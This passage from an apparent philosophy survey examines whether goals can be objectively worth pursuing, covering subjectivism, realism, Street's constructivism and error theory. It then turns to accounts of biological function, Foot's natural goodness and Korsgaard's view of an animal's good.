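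Rosati also questions whether one description of the ideal standpoint can suit everybody. Her own proposal relies on what a person would want under conditions that the person accepts as authoritative, at least when sober and aware. This gives people some say in which adviser they should listen to, so the advice is less likely to seem alien to them. It also means that someone with foolish ideas about good advice may end up with a bad adviser.

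### Williams and the consistently cruel

Williams reached a similar position by asking what it is to have a reason. He held that Owen Wingrave has a reason to enlist only if sound deliberation could lead him from motivations he already has to enlisting, and that the same condition applies to every reason. Williams called reasons that meet this condition internal, and he was sceptical of external ones, which would hold whatever a person's motivations were. Sobel points out that Williams officially gives only a necessary condition for having a reason and does not say how to compare the strength of different reasons.

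The usual objection to Williams's thesis is that it excuses people who are consistently cruel. Most cruel people have some motive for being kinder, such as a wish to be liked or affection for at least one of their victims, and Williams can say that they have a reason to stop. But if a man enjoys bullying his wife and has no motivation that could lead him to stop, however soundly he deliberated, the thesis implies that he has no reason to stop.

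Defenders of the thesis can say that someone may have no reason to stop what he is doing and still be doing wrong. Railton illustrates this with Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks his word, cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave can understand what justice is, and can even use the difference between people who are just and people who only seem so to decide whom to cheat. If someone tells him that his attitude is unjust, he can agree and add, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks that the knave would not be confused. The rest of us would still have reason to call him unjust and to protect ourselves.

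Railton admits that his own account may have an equally uncomfortable result. Some people might be built so that cruelty is part of what is good for them. He would rather condemn such ends as morally bad than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good, which he suspects would be wishful thinking.

These replies let us condemn the bully, which is a large part of what people want from an account of reasons. They don't satisfy someone who thinks the bully is also making a mistake, and that he would see this if he appreciated what his wife's suffering is like and why it matters. Williams can accept "why it matters" only if it means why it matters to the man. Williams's critics need an account of value that explains how suffering could matter whether or not the man could come to care about it.

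### Agony on Tuesdays

Value-based realists hold that facts about our goals, rather than our attitudes towards them, make the goals worth pursuing. For instance, the agony of an operation without anaesthetic gives a patient a reason to avoid it whether or not he wants to. On this view, a person can be wrong about his ends even if he knows all the ordinary facts and his ends are consistent with one another.

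Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, supports this with an imaginary man who cares about his own future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it. He doesn't believe Tuesdays are special, and when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

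The argument runs as follows:

1. The man has no false beliefs that explain his choice, and his aims are consistent.
2. If informed and consistent attitudes make goals worth pursuing, he is right to choose the agony.
3. He is not right to choose it.
4. So something other than his attitudes must determine what is worth pursuing for him.

Street rejects the argument in her *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that if the man's preferences change at midnight, he is in effect at war with himself. On Monday he arranges to suffer on Tuesday, if this is the only way to avoid pain on other days, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. This casts doubt on the argument's first step, because what strikes us as wrong with the man may be his weekly change of mind rather than any single aim.

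A subjectivist might also count the man's Tuesday desires and conclude that he shouldn't choose the agony even on Monday. But if attitudes make things worth pursuing, the subjectivist must explain why desires the man doesn't yet have should bind him on Monday. The problem also arises in ordinary life. A man of thirty may not care how he will live at eighty, though he knows he will care a great deal then, and most of us think he has a reason to save. Shemmer writes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Parfit regarded the inability to explain future reasons as one of subjectivism's main weaknesses.

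We could make the man more consistent by supposing that he doesn't mind the sensations even while he has them on Tuesday. But then it is unclear whether they are pains, and choosing them doesn't seem very wrong. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that there are other ways to understand the case. A realist could imagine, for example, that the man screams on Tuesday and hates what he feels, but calmly maintains throughout that Tuesday's pain is not worth avoiding.

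This version seems to me the best for the realist, or would if it did not also suggest an answer.

The man's hatred of the pain is itself an attitude, so a subjectivist who counts likes and dislikes can say that it gives the man a reason to avoid the pain, whatever he calmly maintains. This makes the case weaker against subjectivists who count every attitude than against those who count only a person's reflective and consistent values.

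### Street and the ideally coherent Caligula

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defends a constructivism based on the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who values things. On her theory, a claim about what a person has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own practical standpoint. She rejects the usual description of constructivism as a view about procedures.

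Schwartz and Velasco discuss Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. If a calculator would help her count, Ann does have a reason to buy one, and her own values make her mistaken. Street's theory therefore provides a standard of correctness, since Ann has the reason whether or not she notices it. But on this theory, Ann is not mistaken to value counting grass unless doing so conflicts with something else she values.

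Grass-counting is harmless, but Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who has all his facts right and values torturing people for fun. Street accepts that such a person would have the reasons his values entail, including conclusive reasons to torture people. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, try to avoid this conclusion by arguing that anyone who values anything is committed to moral principles. Street doubts that valuing something is enough to commit a person to anything so substantial.

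She can make the conclusion easier to accept by pointing out that real tyrants are seldom consistent, and that many of them probably have reasons to stop that they refuse to recognise. Caligula's reason to torture people also doesn't give anyone else a reason to let him, and our own values give us excellent reasons to stop him.

For many realists this is not enough. They are more certain that torturing people for fun is wrong for everyone, Caligula included, than they could be of any theory about the nature of value, so they reject any theory that implies otherwise. Street can ask what realists gain by calling Caligula mistaken, since this would not move him, but people who call him mistaken are not usually trying to move him. Her better reply, which relies on the Darwinian dilemma, is that if the truth about value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, realists need some reason to think that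 we have found it and Caligula has not.

### Error theory

J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that people who call something good commonly claim that it is good independently of what anyone wants. Like Street, he thought that nothing has this kind of value, and in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) he concluded that all such claims are false. He argued that objective values would have to be very strange, because if something had such a value, that alone would require people to pursue it, whatever they cared about.

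If Mackie is right, no goal is correct or incorrect in the attitude-independent sense. That includes the goals of Parfit's man and Caligula, as well as those of a nurse who spends her life relieving pain.

Much of the distinction between the two readings survives. People still regard some goals as worthwhile, so the subjective reading is unaffected. Lonnie is still wrong about the milk, because he wants to feel better and it will make him feel worse. Mackie did not object to judgements that are correct relative to an aim or an accepted standard, such as the judgement that an apple is below its grade. He denied that anything outside our attitudes makes an aim or standard the right one to have.

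Error theorists and subjectivists therefore agree about nearly everything Lonnie should do, but they disagree about whether people who call a goal worthwhile have been claiming more than subjectivism can support. Railton suggests a way to avoid the error. He argues that moral facts seem strange because they are supposed to give every rational being a reason, regardless of what that being desires. If we give up that claim, facts about what is good for Lonnie are no stranger than ordinary facts about his body.

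### Cheap realism

Timothy Williamson defends realism about value in *Good as Usual* (2025). He argues that people often express truths about value that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that they know many of these truths. According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), this realism follows from Williamson's general view that properties are so plentiful that any normative predicate corresponds to one. The argument needs no assumptions specific to value, and Williamson calls it "a rather cheap way of establishing realism about value".

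Street's objection to a related kind of realism was that a community with different attitudes might use the word "good" for a different property, and no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would then show whose use was better. Williamson replies that both communities could be stating truths that don't depend on their minds. Their attitudes affect which property the word picks out, but something similar is true of every word. He adds that one of the properties might still be more natural, meaning that it marks a more genuine division in the world.

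Clarke-Doane agrees that realism is easy to establish, and thinks this is why it disappoints. He argues that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. We can apply his argument to Parfit's man by imagining a community whose word "worthwhile-T" works like our "worthwhile" except that it ignores pain on future Tuesdays. It is true that choosing agony on a future Tuesday is not worthwhile, and also true that it is worthwhile-T, so neither community has made a factual error. But someone who knows both truths still has to decide which day to book the operation for.

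Clarke-Doane considers several ways to close this gap:

- We might say that it is worthwhile to do what is worthwhile. But it is also worthwhile-T to do what is worthwhile-T.
- We might follow whichever property is more natural. Matti Eklund compares this to two communities whose words for "tasty" pick out different properties. If one property turned out to correspond to a particular chemical element, nobody would conclude that the community using that word had better taste in food.
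- We might deny that properties like being worthwhile-T exist. We would still have to decide whether to be guided by the one that does.
- We might say that knowing what is worthwhile just is settling what to do. But if "settling" describes another fact, the same question arises about it, and if it expresses a commitment, then a commitment has closed the question and knowledge has not.

He doubts that people need knowledge of value to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can reach the child. She doesn't need to know that helping would be good.

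Clarke-Doane concludes that only non-cognitivists, such as expressivists, avoid the problem, since they count the judgement itself as a practical attitude. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe the main difficulty for expressivism. If a student's judgement that she ought to study amounts to an intention to study, it is hard to see how she could make that judgement and still watch television instead. Expressivists can distinguish the judgement from the intention, but then they have to explain how the judgement leads her to act.

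The argument doesn't favour subjectivism either. What Lonnie-Plus would want and what follows from Ann's values are also matters of fact, so Lonnie and Ann could know them and still ask what to do. A realist can reasonably reply that we shouldn't expect knowledge of any fact to replace a decision. For example, however much Lonnie knows about milk, he still has to put down the glass himself. But this reply also means we should expect less of realism. Realism lets us say truly that Caligula is mistaken, but it doesn't show why he should care more about being mistaken than about being mistaken-T.

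### Which senses of "objective" each account secures

The table compares the accounts by the three senses of "objective". An account secures correctness if it allows that people can be wrong about what is worth pursuing.

| Account | Correctness | Attitude-independence | Validity for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual-desire subjectivism | Yes, but mainly about means | No | Only for those who want the goal achieved |
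| Informed-desire subjectivism, which Sobel defends | Yes, about means and ends | No | Only for those who would want it achieved if informed |
| Railton's objective interests | Yes, about means and ends | Only in part, since a person's tastes help to fix his interests | Not from the account alone |
| Williams's internal reasons | Yes, within the reach of sound deliberation | No | Only for those whose own motivations support it |
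| Parfit's value-based realism | Yes, even for consistent and informed aims | Yes | Not without a further argument |
| Street's constructivism | Yes, by the standard of the person's own values | No | Only for those whose own values entail it |
| Mackie's error theory | Only relative to an aim or standard | No | Only relative to the others' aims or standards |
| Williamson's realism | Yes | Yes, though Clarke-Doane denies that this settles what to do | Not without a further argument |

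## What functional success is, and whether it is already a kind of value

A thing has functional success when it reliably performs its function. Most accounts of what makes a goal correct to pursue begin with an agent who wants or values something. A heart has no wants or values, but a cardiologist can still find that it is working badly. If working well were already a kind of value, some things would be good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, and biologists could study them. To assess functional success, we first need to know what gives a thing a function.

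The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists three things that philosophers usually want from an account of function. It should let a thing's function help to explain something. It should distinguish functions from lucky uses, such as a nose holding up glasses. And it should allow a thing to have a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does.

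### Four accounts of function

On the most permissive account, a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. Cummins, in *Functional Analysis*, argues that we appeal to the heart's function to explain how blood circulates, not why animals have hearts. His formal definition, quoted in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, is roughly that a part *x* in a system *S* has the function of doing *F*, relative to some analysis of *S*'s capacity to do *G*, if *x* can do *F* in *S* and the analysis adequately explains the capacity to do *G* partly by citing *x*'s ability to do *F*. The definition fits a car's pistons as well as a heart. But it doesn't allow for malfunction, as Cummins accepts. A heart that has a hole in it and can't circulate enough blood lacks the function of doing so.

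For Larry Wright, a thing's function explains why that thing exists. The function of *X* is to do *Z* if *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* is a result of *X*'s being there. Nguyen's *A Functional Naturalism* discusses a counterexample from Mark Bedau. A stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from its being there, so it meets Wright's conditions even though creating backwash is not its function.

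Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of the trait. People have hearts because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants. This makes malfunction easy to explain, since a heart that stops pumping still has the history that made pumping its function.

Critics object that William Harvey knew what hearts were for in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that she is offering a scientific theory of functions, not an analysis of what people mean by the word. Another difficulty is that a trait's effects can change. Feathers may have spread because they helped in courtship, and only later kept animals warm and helped them fly. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore defines a trait's function by recent selection only.

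Cummins's deeper objection is that an organism has a trait because its genes specify it, whatever the trait does. For example, some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a sac that expels excess water and keeps freshwater species from bursting. Their marine relatives have the same sac, although their problem is losing water. Cummins argues that natural selection can eliminate bad genetic plans but can't create good ones. This is fair as a claim about a single organism. But a defender of the selection account can answer that it is meant to explain why a trait is common in a population, and eliminating the alternatives does help explain that.

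Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, look for the explanation in how an organism works now. In their view, a part has a function in a system if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the system's organisation.
2. The system's organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system produces several distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

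A heart keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body keeps the heart alive. Oxygen also keeps the body alive, but the body doesn't make it, so oxygen is useful to the body but has no function in it. A candle flame maintains itself by vaporising wax and drawing in air, but everything in it contributes in the same way, so no part has a function of its own.

Sex organs are a problem for this account because they don't maintain the animal that has them. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these organs help maintain a larger system, made up of many individuals and lasting for generations. They admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) returns to the subject.

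It is natural to explain a tool's function by somebody's purpose. A watch has the function of telling the time because its maker intended it to, and a flat rock can become a seat because a walker decides to use it as one. The maker's and user's purposes may differ, as when someone opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver.

The table applies these definitions to five cases.

| Case | Contribution to a capacity | Selected effect | Upkeep of a system that maintains the part | Designer's or user's purpose |
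|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart's pumping | A function, relative to circulation | A function | A function | No function, since nobody designed the heart |
| A heart's sound | No function relative to circulation, but possibly one relative to medical diagnosis | No function | Not the heart's primary function, but possibly a secondary one if diagnosis keeps people alive | A use, for a doctor with a stethoscope |
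| The pumping of a heart in a perfect copy with no history | A function | No function, since the copy has no ancestors | A function once the copy's body starts to maintain its heart | No function if the copy arose by chance |
| A thermostat's turning on the heating | A function, relative to keeping the room warm | No function by natural selection, though it fits Wright's wider formula | No function, since the heating system does not maintain the thermostat | A function |
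| A virus's protein that lets it enter cells | A function, relative to infection | A function | Doubtful, since the host cell makes the protein | No function, unless someone engineered the virus |

The perfect copy is a version of Donald Davidson's Swampman, a man formed by chance when lightning rearranges some particles. Most people would expect a doctor to say that Swampman's heart is working well. A selection theorist has to say that it only behaves like a heart that is working well. That sounds strange, but it may not matter much, because no such copy exists. The virus is a more practical test. Its protein works extremely well on two of the accounts, but this doesn't benefit the people it infects.

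### Success and its neighbours

Functional success is different from reaching a goal. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than 20 degrees, but someone has left the windows open and the room stays at 15. The thermostat is working perfectly, though the room never reaches the temperature its owner wants. Next door, the thermostat is broken, but the owner still gets the 20 degrees he wants because the afternoon sun happens to warm the room.

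Functional success also differs from survival. Cummins points out that some salmon die because their sex organs perform their function. A part can also fail without killing its owner. Mossio and colleagues give the example of eyes, which have a function in human beings although blind people can survive.

Functioning well does not always help an animal to reproduce, either. Cummins imagines that flying no longer helps pigeons to maintain their species, perhaps because they have plenty of food nearby and no serious predators, so flying wastes energy. We would still say that their wings enable them to fly, and that something is wrong with a pigeon whose wing is broken. A selection theorist who counts only recent selection might have to disagree, but only after many generations.

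Functional success can occur without satisfaction, and Nguyen gives the example of a man undergoing terrible torture with no chance of escape. His heart pumps as well as it ever did, and by keeping him alive it prolongs his agony. Conversely, a man with a liver disease that hasn't yet caused any symptoms may be entirely content.

### Whether a standard is a value

On accounts that allow for malfunction, a thing's function sets a standard for how well it works. It doesn't follow that meeting the standard is good. Someone can call a thumbscrew a good one because it works well without thinking there is anything good about its working, and may even wish it didn't work.

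Mossio and colleagues think that self-maintaining systems have more robust norms. We set the standard for a thumbscrew, whereas an organism has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist. They take this to show what the organism is "supposed" to do, without appealing to anyone's opinion. Yet they say the same of simple self-maintaining systems, including a candle flame, which must keep vaporising wax or it will go out. It doesn't follow that the flame ought to keep burning, unless we add that it is good for it to do so, and we can't learn that from the physics of candles. If we need to add this for a flame, it is hard to see why we wouldn't for an organism.

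This suggests that facts about functions contain no value. Nguyen calls the general view behind this value-free naturalism, which holds that science can in principle describe everything real and that scientific facts are free of value. He accepts the first claim but argues that some scientific facts are evaluative, because biologists explain things by their functions and functions involve what is good for an organism.

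### Nguyen's argument

Nguyen first tries to show that functions don't depend on natural selection. Biologists are trying to build living cells from non-living molecules, and he imagines the first clear success, a cell he calls Eve. Eve has a part, the metaboliser, that takes in and uses energy. Its function seems to be to maintain Eve's metabolism, even though Eve has no parents and did not evolve.

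To answer the objection that the function comes from the intentions of Eve's makers, Nguyen adds a second biologist, Alice, who is good at building such cells. After hitting her head, Alice comes to believe that the metaboliser stores information and that the information-storing part runs the metabolism. She can still assemble the molecules, and she builds Steve, an exact physical copy of Eve, intending Steve's metaboliser to store information. If the metaboliser's function is still to maintain Steve's metabolism, that function comes neither from natural selection nor from anyone's intentions.

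Nguyen thinks only someone already committed to a theory would deny that Steve's metaboliser has this function. He also assumes that having parts with functions is an intrinsic property, so exact physical copies must share it. That assumption needs more defence than he gives it. An exact copy of a banknote is a forgery because being genuine depends on where the note came from. A selection theorist thinks functions depend on history in the same way.

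His main argument is this:

1. Some parts of organisms have biological functions.
2. If value-free naturalism is true, no biological fact is about an evaluative property.
3. Having a biological function is an evaluative property.
4. So value-free naturalism is false.

Nguyen supports the third step with a principle he calls the Teleological Conditional ("teleological" explanations appeal to purposes or functions). According to this principle, a part of a living thing has the function of doing something only if doing it is, in itself, good for that living thing. Pumping blood is good for the heart's owner. The sound of the heartbeat is neither good nor bad for the owner in itself, and Nguyen thinks this explains why hearts don't have the function of making it.

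The man under torture looks like a counterexample, since his heart still has its function although he would be better off dead. Nguyen answers that staying alive is good for him in one respect, even if bad for him overall, and that the principle requires only this.

The heart's sound gives Nguyen less support than he needs, because selection theorists can explain it too. Natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood, and the noise came with the pumping. A greater difficulty comes from species he discusses, such as salmon, whose adrenal glands release a flood of hormones during mating. The hormones probably help the animals keep going, and then kill them. Nguyen says this is good for the animal in one respect, because it helps it reproduce. But why is reproducing good for an animal that is about to die? If the answer is that its organs are for reproduction, then the good depends on the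 function, and Nguyen can't use it to explain the function.

He could reply that reproduction is in the animal's interests and that this has no further explanation. He allows that defenders of his view may disagree about what makes something good for an organism, or whether anything makes it so. For now, he thinks examples such as water making a plant better off are enough to convey the idea.

Nguyen also challenges his opponents to find a value-free account of function that has no counterexamples. Bedau's example of a stick stuck against a rock in a stream shows that being part of a self-perpetuating process is not enough for something to have a function. Requiring that the thing belong to something alive doesn't help, since a tree's branch could sag into a stream and get stuck in the same way.

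But Mossio and colleagues' account seems to handle both cases. The stick doesn't produce various structures that maintain it in different ways, and the branch's being stuck does nothing to maintain the tree. The account can also fit Nguyen's view of Steve, since Steve and Steve's metaboliser keep each other going. Nguyen could object that this changes the subject, because people ordinarily think that a heart is for pumping blood partly because pumping blood is good for its owner. He gives such beliefs a lot of weight and recognises that others may not. But if biologists can work with the value-free notion, it is not clear that science gives us any reason to believe in the value.

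Even if Nguyen is right, the resulting value is a functional good, something that keeps an organism in working order. Showing that it is also a final good requires a further argument.

### Foot's natural goodness

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot argued that describing a living thing as a member of its species already involves standards by which it can be good or defective. She did not try to derive value from a neutral description of organisms. Von Kriegstein notes in *Perfection and Success* that philosophers in this tradition treat nature as normative from the start. They are interested in what it is to be good as a member of a kind, so they are not offering theories of well-being.

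Foot relies on Michael Thompson's work on sentences such as "The domestic cat has four legs", which have the form "The *S* does *F*" (or "has *F*" or "is *F*"), where *S* is a kind of living thing. In Thompson's view, these sentences describe a form of life, and we understand what an individual organism is doing by seeing it as an instance of that form. A naturalist who watches one mayfly needs some idea of how mayflies live even to recognise that it is breeding. Such sentences don't mean that every member of the kind does *F*, or even that most do. The sentence about cats is still true if a cat loses a leg in an accident. In one of Thompson's examples, the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, although most mayflies die long before they can breed.

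Not every sentence of this kind gives us a standard. Foot compares the peacock's bright tail with the blue patch on a blue tit's head. If the patch plays no part in the bird's life, a blue tit without one has nothing wrong with it, whereas a peacock with a drab tail may fail to attract a mate. So she adds a condition about what a feature does for members of the species. An oak shows how the account works:

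1. Oaks live by growing, maintaining themselves and reproducing.
2. An oak is tall and heavy and can't live along the ground as a creeper does, so it stays upright by means of deep, sturdy roots.
3. So an oak ought to have deep, sturdy roots.
4. This oak has shallow, weak ones, so it is defective in that respect.

Here "ought" does not mean that anyone should do something about the oak. The roots also don't need a history of selection to have a function, because Foot distinguishes functions from adaptations. Whether a feature is an adaptation depends on the history of the species, while its function, in her sense, depends on its place in the lives that members of the species lead. Her view is close to what Mossio and colleagues say about upkeep, except that she looks at the life of the species and includes reproduction from the beginning.

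She then applies the pattern to animals that cooperate. She argues that a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, even if it is well fed. So is a bee that finds nectar but doesn't perform the dance that would lead other bees to it.

Human beings need one another's help too, and we often can't get it by force or affection. Following Anscombe, Foot argues that we need ways to bind ourselves to do things for one another, and promising is one of them. A person who breaks promises whenever it suits him therefore has a defect as a human being. The defect is in his will, not his body, but Foot thinks we recognize it by the same pattern of reasoning we use to judge a plant's roots defective.

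Foot discusses a nineteenth-century explorer who had promised a servant never to photograph him. One day the servant fell asleep, and the explorer could have taken the picture without the servant knowing. He kept his promise. Breaking it might have done no damage, but Foot argues that a person whom others can trust only when they are awake lacks something that human beings need in one another.

### Natural traits that do harm

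Peter Geach wrote that people need virtues as bees need stings. An individual bee may die by stinging, but bees still need stings. Foot can accept this and say much the same about salmon. A trait may be good for members of a species to have without benefiting every member that has it. Natural goodness is therefore different from what is good for the individual, and someone who wants to know whether keeping a promise would benefit him won't learn the answer from Foot's account of promising.

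Traits that harm others don't seem to pose a problem for the theory if we consider only animals. A cuckoo chick in a warbler's nest pushes the other eggs out soon after it hatches. A chick too weak to do this would be a defective cuckoo, even though its weakness would be better for the warblers. Nobody thinks we should therefore admire or help the strong chick.

But applying the same pattern to human beings could have ugly results. Suppose we found that men had always fought their rivals, and that those who did raised more children. We might then have to say that the human male fights his rivals, and that a gentle man has something wrong with him, like an oak with shallow roots.

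Foot's defenders reply that this confuses the history of our species with the form of our life. Even if men have often fought, and fighting once helped them to leave descendants, it does not follow that human beings now need men to fight. Foot also denied that living well is the same for us as it is for plants and animals. She counted the inability to have children as a defect, for example, but did not think that choosing not to have them is in itself a bad choice, since human beings can have other good things to do with their lives.

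This seems right about childlessness, but it weakens the comparison with oaks. We could say what an oak needs because we knew that oaks live by growing, surviving and reproducing. If the human good includes much more than that, we have to know what else belongs in it. Someone who thinks that glory in battle is part of a good human life will list different human defects, and studying how people live may not be enough to correct him. He would probably be wrong, but we would show this by arguing about the value of glory, which we could have done without Foot's comparison.

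### The wolf that asks why

John McDowell raises a different problem in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). He imagines a wolf that acquires reason, so that it can step back from its inclinations and ask whether to follow them. Wolves hunt in packs, and until now this wolf has simply hunted with the others. It notices that it could idle through the hunt and still get some of the meat, and it asks why it should do its share of the work.

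We could tell the wolf that wolves need to cooperate in the hunt, and it could agree and still ask its question. Part of the difficulty is logical. Human beings have 32 teeth, and Tom is a human being, but it doesn't follow that Tom has 32 teeth. Similarly, wolves need to hunt together, but it doesn't follow that this wolf needs to hunt today. If we add that a wolf that doesn't hunt is defective, the wolf may ask why it should mind being defective.

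The wolf might ask this for unselfish reasons, such as having noticed that hunting is cruel to deer. Reason lets it consider many things that played no part in how wolves lived before, and it would be odd if it could properly act only on considerations that suited wolves without reason.

Foot replies that acting well for reasons is itself part of natural goodness in a rational creature. She denies that we can first work out what an agent has reason to do from its desires or interests, and then ask whether it has reason to be good. If keeping a promise is part of acting well as a human being, a person who sees no reason to keep one is reasoning badly. Once we have shown him that he has a reason, he cannot sensibly ask, "Why should I do what I have reason to do?"

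This shows that the wolf can't take for granted that its own advantage is the test of what counts as a reason. If it asks why it should hunt when it could eat without hunting, we can ask why that should settle the matter. But the wolf wanted to know whether the way wolves live gives it any reason at all, not why it should do what it has reason to do. Foot's reply helps only if we have already accepted that the way wolves live gives it a reason.

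Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), offers a way to avoid relying on how wolves used to live. She argues that most animals have a characteristic way of life that they can't choose to change, whereas the characteristic human way of life is a rational one, which consists in doing what we can rightly see we have reason to do. A wolf that could reason would likewise no longer live as wolves do, so facts about how packs used to live would not settle how it ought to live.

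Thompson adds that we know mayflies only by observation, but we also know our own form of life from the inside, by living it and thinking about what to do. If so, the wolf is wrong to treat "what creatures like me need" as a report about some animals it happens to resemble, because it is already exercising its form of life when it asks its question.

These replies answer the objection that the theory lets natural facts determine what we have reason to do, but they also mean that much less follows from those facts. If the characteristic human life is one of doing what we rightly see reason to do, we need some way to tell when we see it rightly, and facts about teeth or roots don't provide one. McDowell thinks that a decent upbringing enables people to recognise reasons they could not derive from facts about the species. On that view, Foot may be right that a person who habitually breaks promises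 is defective as a human being, but we recognise the defect because we already understand what is wrong with breaking promises.

Foot's account provides a standard that doesn't depend on the wolf's wishes. A lazy wolf can be a bad wolf whatever it thinks of itself. But as the thumbscrew example shows, meeting such a standard may still not be worth pursuing.

### Perfectionism about well-being

One could set aside the standards of the species and say that functioning well as a human being is good for the person who does it. Von Kriegstein examines this view. In the version he calls reductivist perfectionism, a person's well-being consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature. The theory needs a list of these capacities and an account of what it is to develop and exercise them, and neither can rely on further judgements about value if the theory is to explain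 value. George Sher admits that it would be circular to count a capacity as fundamental because using it is valuable, and then explain that value by saying the capacity is fundamental.

Some defenders argue directly for the principle that exercising central human capacities is good for people. Von Kriegstein criticizes an indirect argument for it. Many people find it plausible that well-being includes things like knowledge, achievement and pleasure, but a bare list doesn't explain what they have in common. Perfectionists claim to explain this, and Gwen Bradford calls that the main reason their theory is superior. Thomas Hurka, for instance, derives the value of knowledge from our capacity to reason about what to believe. Bradford derives the value of achievement from our capacities to plan and to make an effort.

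Critics had already complained that the theory has trouble explaining why pleasure is good, and that it might count pointless or horrible activities as good, such as producing elaborate sweat stains or devising sophisticated tortures. Von Kriegstein argues that it can't even explain knowledge and achievement, which were supposed to be its best examples, because both require success and people can exercise their capacities perfectly well without succeeding.

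He gives the example of two equally outstanding young women who submit equally strong applications to the University of Southern California in successive years. The university accepts the first but rejects the second, only because it gave unusually many places that year to recruits for the women's rowing team. The first woman has achieved something and the second hasn't, but it is hard to believe that the second exercised any central human capacity less well. Similarly, someone who reasons impeccably from misleading evidence ends up with a false belief instead of knowledge, though there may be nothing wrong with how she used her mind.

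A perfectionist could accept that success adds nothing, and von Kriegstein thinks this is the reply perfectionists should give. The second applicant would then have everything that was valuable about the first one's achievement. But most people think it is better to succeed than to fail, even when only luck makes the difference, so the theory would no longer match the list it was supposed to explain.

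Sher and Bradford try instead to make success part of fully exercising our capacities. They suggest that if our capacity to reason about what to believe aims at truth, we exercise it fully only when we reach the truth. Von Kriegstein thinks Sher makes a good case that this capacity aims at truth, but a true belief can fall short of knowledge. Someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true and perhaps reasonable belief, but she doesn't know what time it is. Bradford says the capacity aims at knowledge, or whatever the best state of this kind is, but von Kriegstein finds no compelling argument for that.

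Even if a capacity has an aim, reaching it may not show that someone exercised the capacity better. Both applicants aimed at a place and pursued it equally well. The thermostats are a similar case, since the one in the cold room did its job and the one in the warm room did not.

Perfectionists can probably adjust their account of human nature, or of what it is to exercise a capacity, until it yields a plausible list. Von Kriegstein doesn't deny this, but he argues that a theory adjusted to fit the list gets no independent support from fitting it. Perfectionists need to show directly that exercising central human capacities is good for people. He finds that principle somewhat plausible, but he doubts that many people would hold on to it under pressure. He suspects that if we discovered that discriminating against outsiders was one of our central capacities, most of us would give up the principle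 rather than conclude that discrimination was good for those who practised it.

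## Korsgaard's argument from functioning well to having a good

McDowell's wolf could admit that it was a bad wolf and still ask why it should mind. An ordinary wolf never asks this, but it minds how it is doing, since it suffers when hurt and enjoys eating when hungry. As Korsgaard argues in *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature* (2020), this is why things can be good or bad for it. She draws on Aristotle's idea that a living thing's good consists in functioning well as the kind of thing it is, and on Kant's idea that nothing would have value without beings who value things.

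Korsgaard asks what it is to have a good, that is, to be something whose life can go well or badly for it. Philosophers more often ask which things are good. G. E. Moore's list included friendship, knowledge and the experience of beauty. He held that their goodness is a simple property, like redness, which we recognise by intuition. Korsgaard objects that if Moore were right, there would be no point in arguing about the human good, and no explanation of why anything is good. She wants an account that lets us work out what is good for a creature by learning how it functions.

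Korsgaard begins with a puzzle about the word "good". We call a car good if it has the properties that enable it to do what cars are for. We also use "good" for the ends we pursue for their own sake, and for lives in which people achieve them. But a life, unlike a car, isn't for anything, so it is unclear what standard we are using when we call one good.

### Two senses of "good for you"

Suppose Alfred admits that broccoli is good for him but no longer cares. He isn't contradicting himself, because he means that broccoli helps keep his body in working order, as oil does for an engine. This is the functional sense of "good for". But someone who tells Alfred to eat his broccoli because it is good for him is usually trying to give him a reason to eat it. She means that his life will go better in a way that ought to matter to him. This is the final sense of "good for", which concerns what is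 worth having as an end, or what contributes to it.

A whetstone is good for a knife only in the functional sense. As Korsgaard points out in *Animal Selves and the Good*, a knife has no point of view from which being sharp could be good. A cow does have one, so when we say that her life is good for her, we mean that it is good from her point of view. A farmer may value the cow's life highly, but that makes it good from his point of view, not hers. Jeff Sebo, in a review of Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures*, describes the contrast as one between an external standard, which sets a thing's functional good, and an internal standard, which sets its final good.

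The two senses are different, so Korsgaard has to explain how something good for an animal in the functional sense could also be good for it in the final sense.

### The argument

Her argument has the following steps:

1. Anything that has a function has things that are functionally good for it, namely whatever helps it to function well.
2. An agent is a functional system, because success in action requires reliability.
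3. An agent values what promotes its ends, and its own good condition promotes them.
4. An organism's end is to maintain itself.
5. Animals maintain themselves partly through conscious states, such as hunger, fear and pleasure, which roughly track what is functionally good for them.
6. So what is functionally good for an animal is also good from the animal's own point of view, and is its final good.

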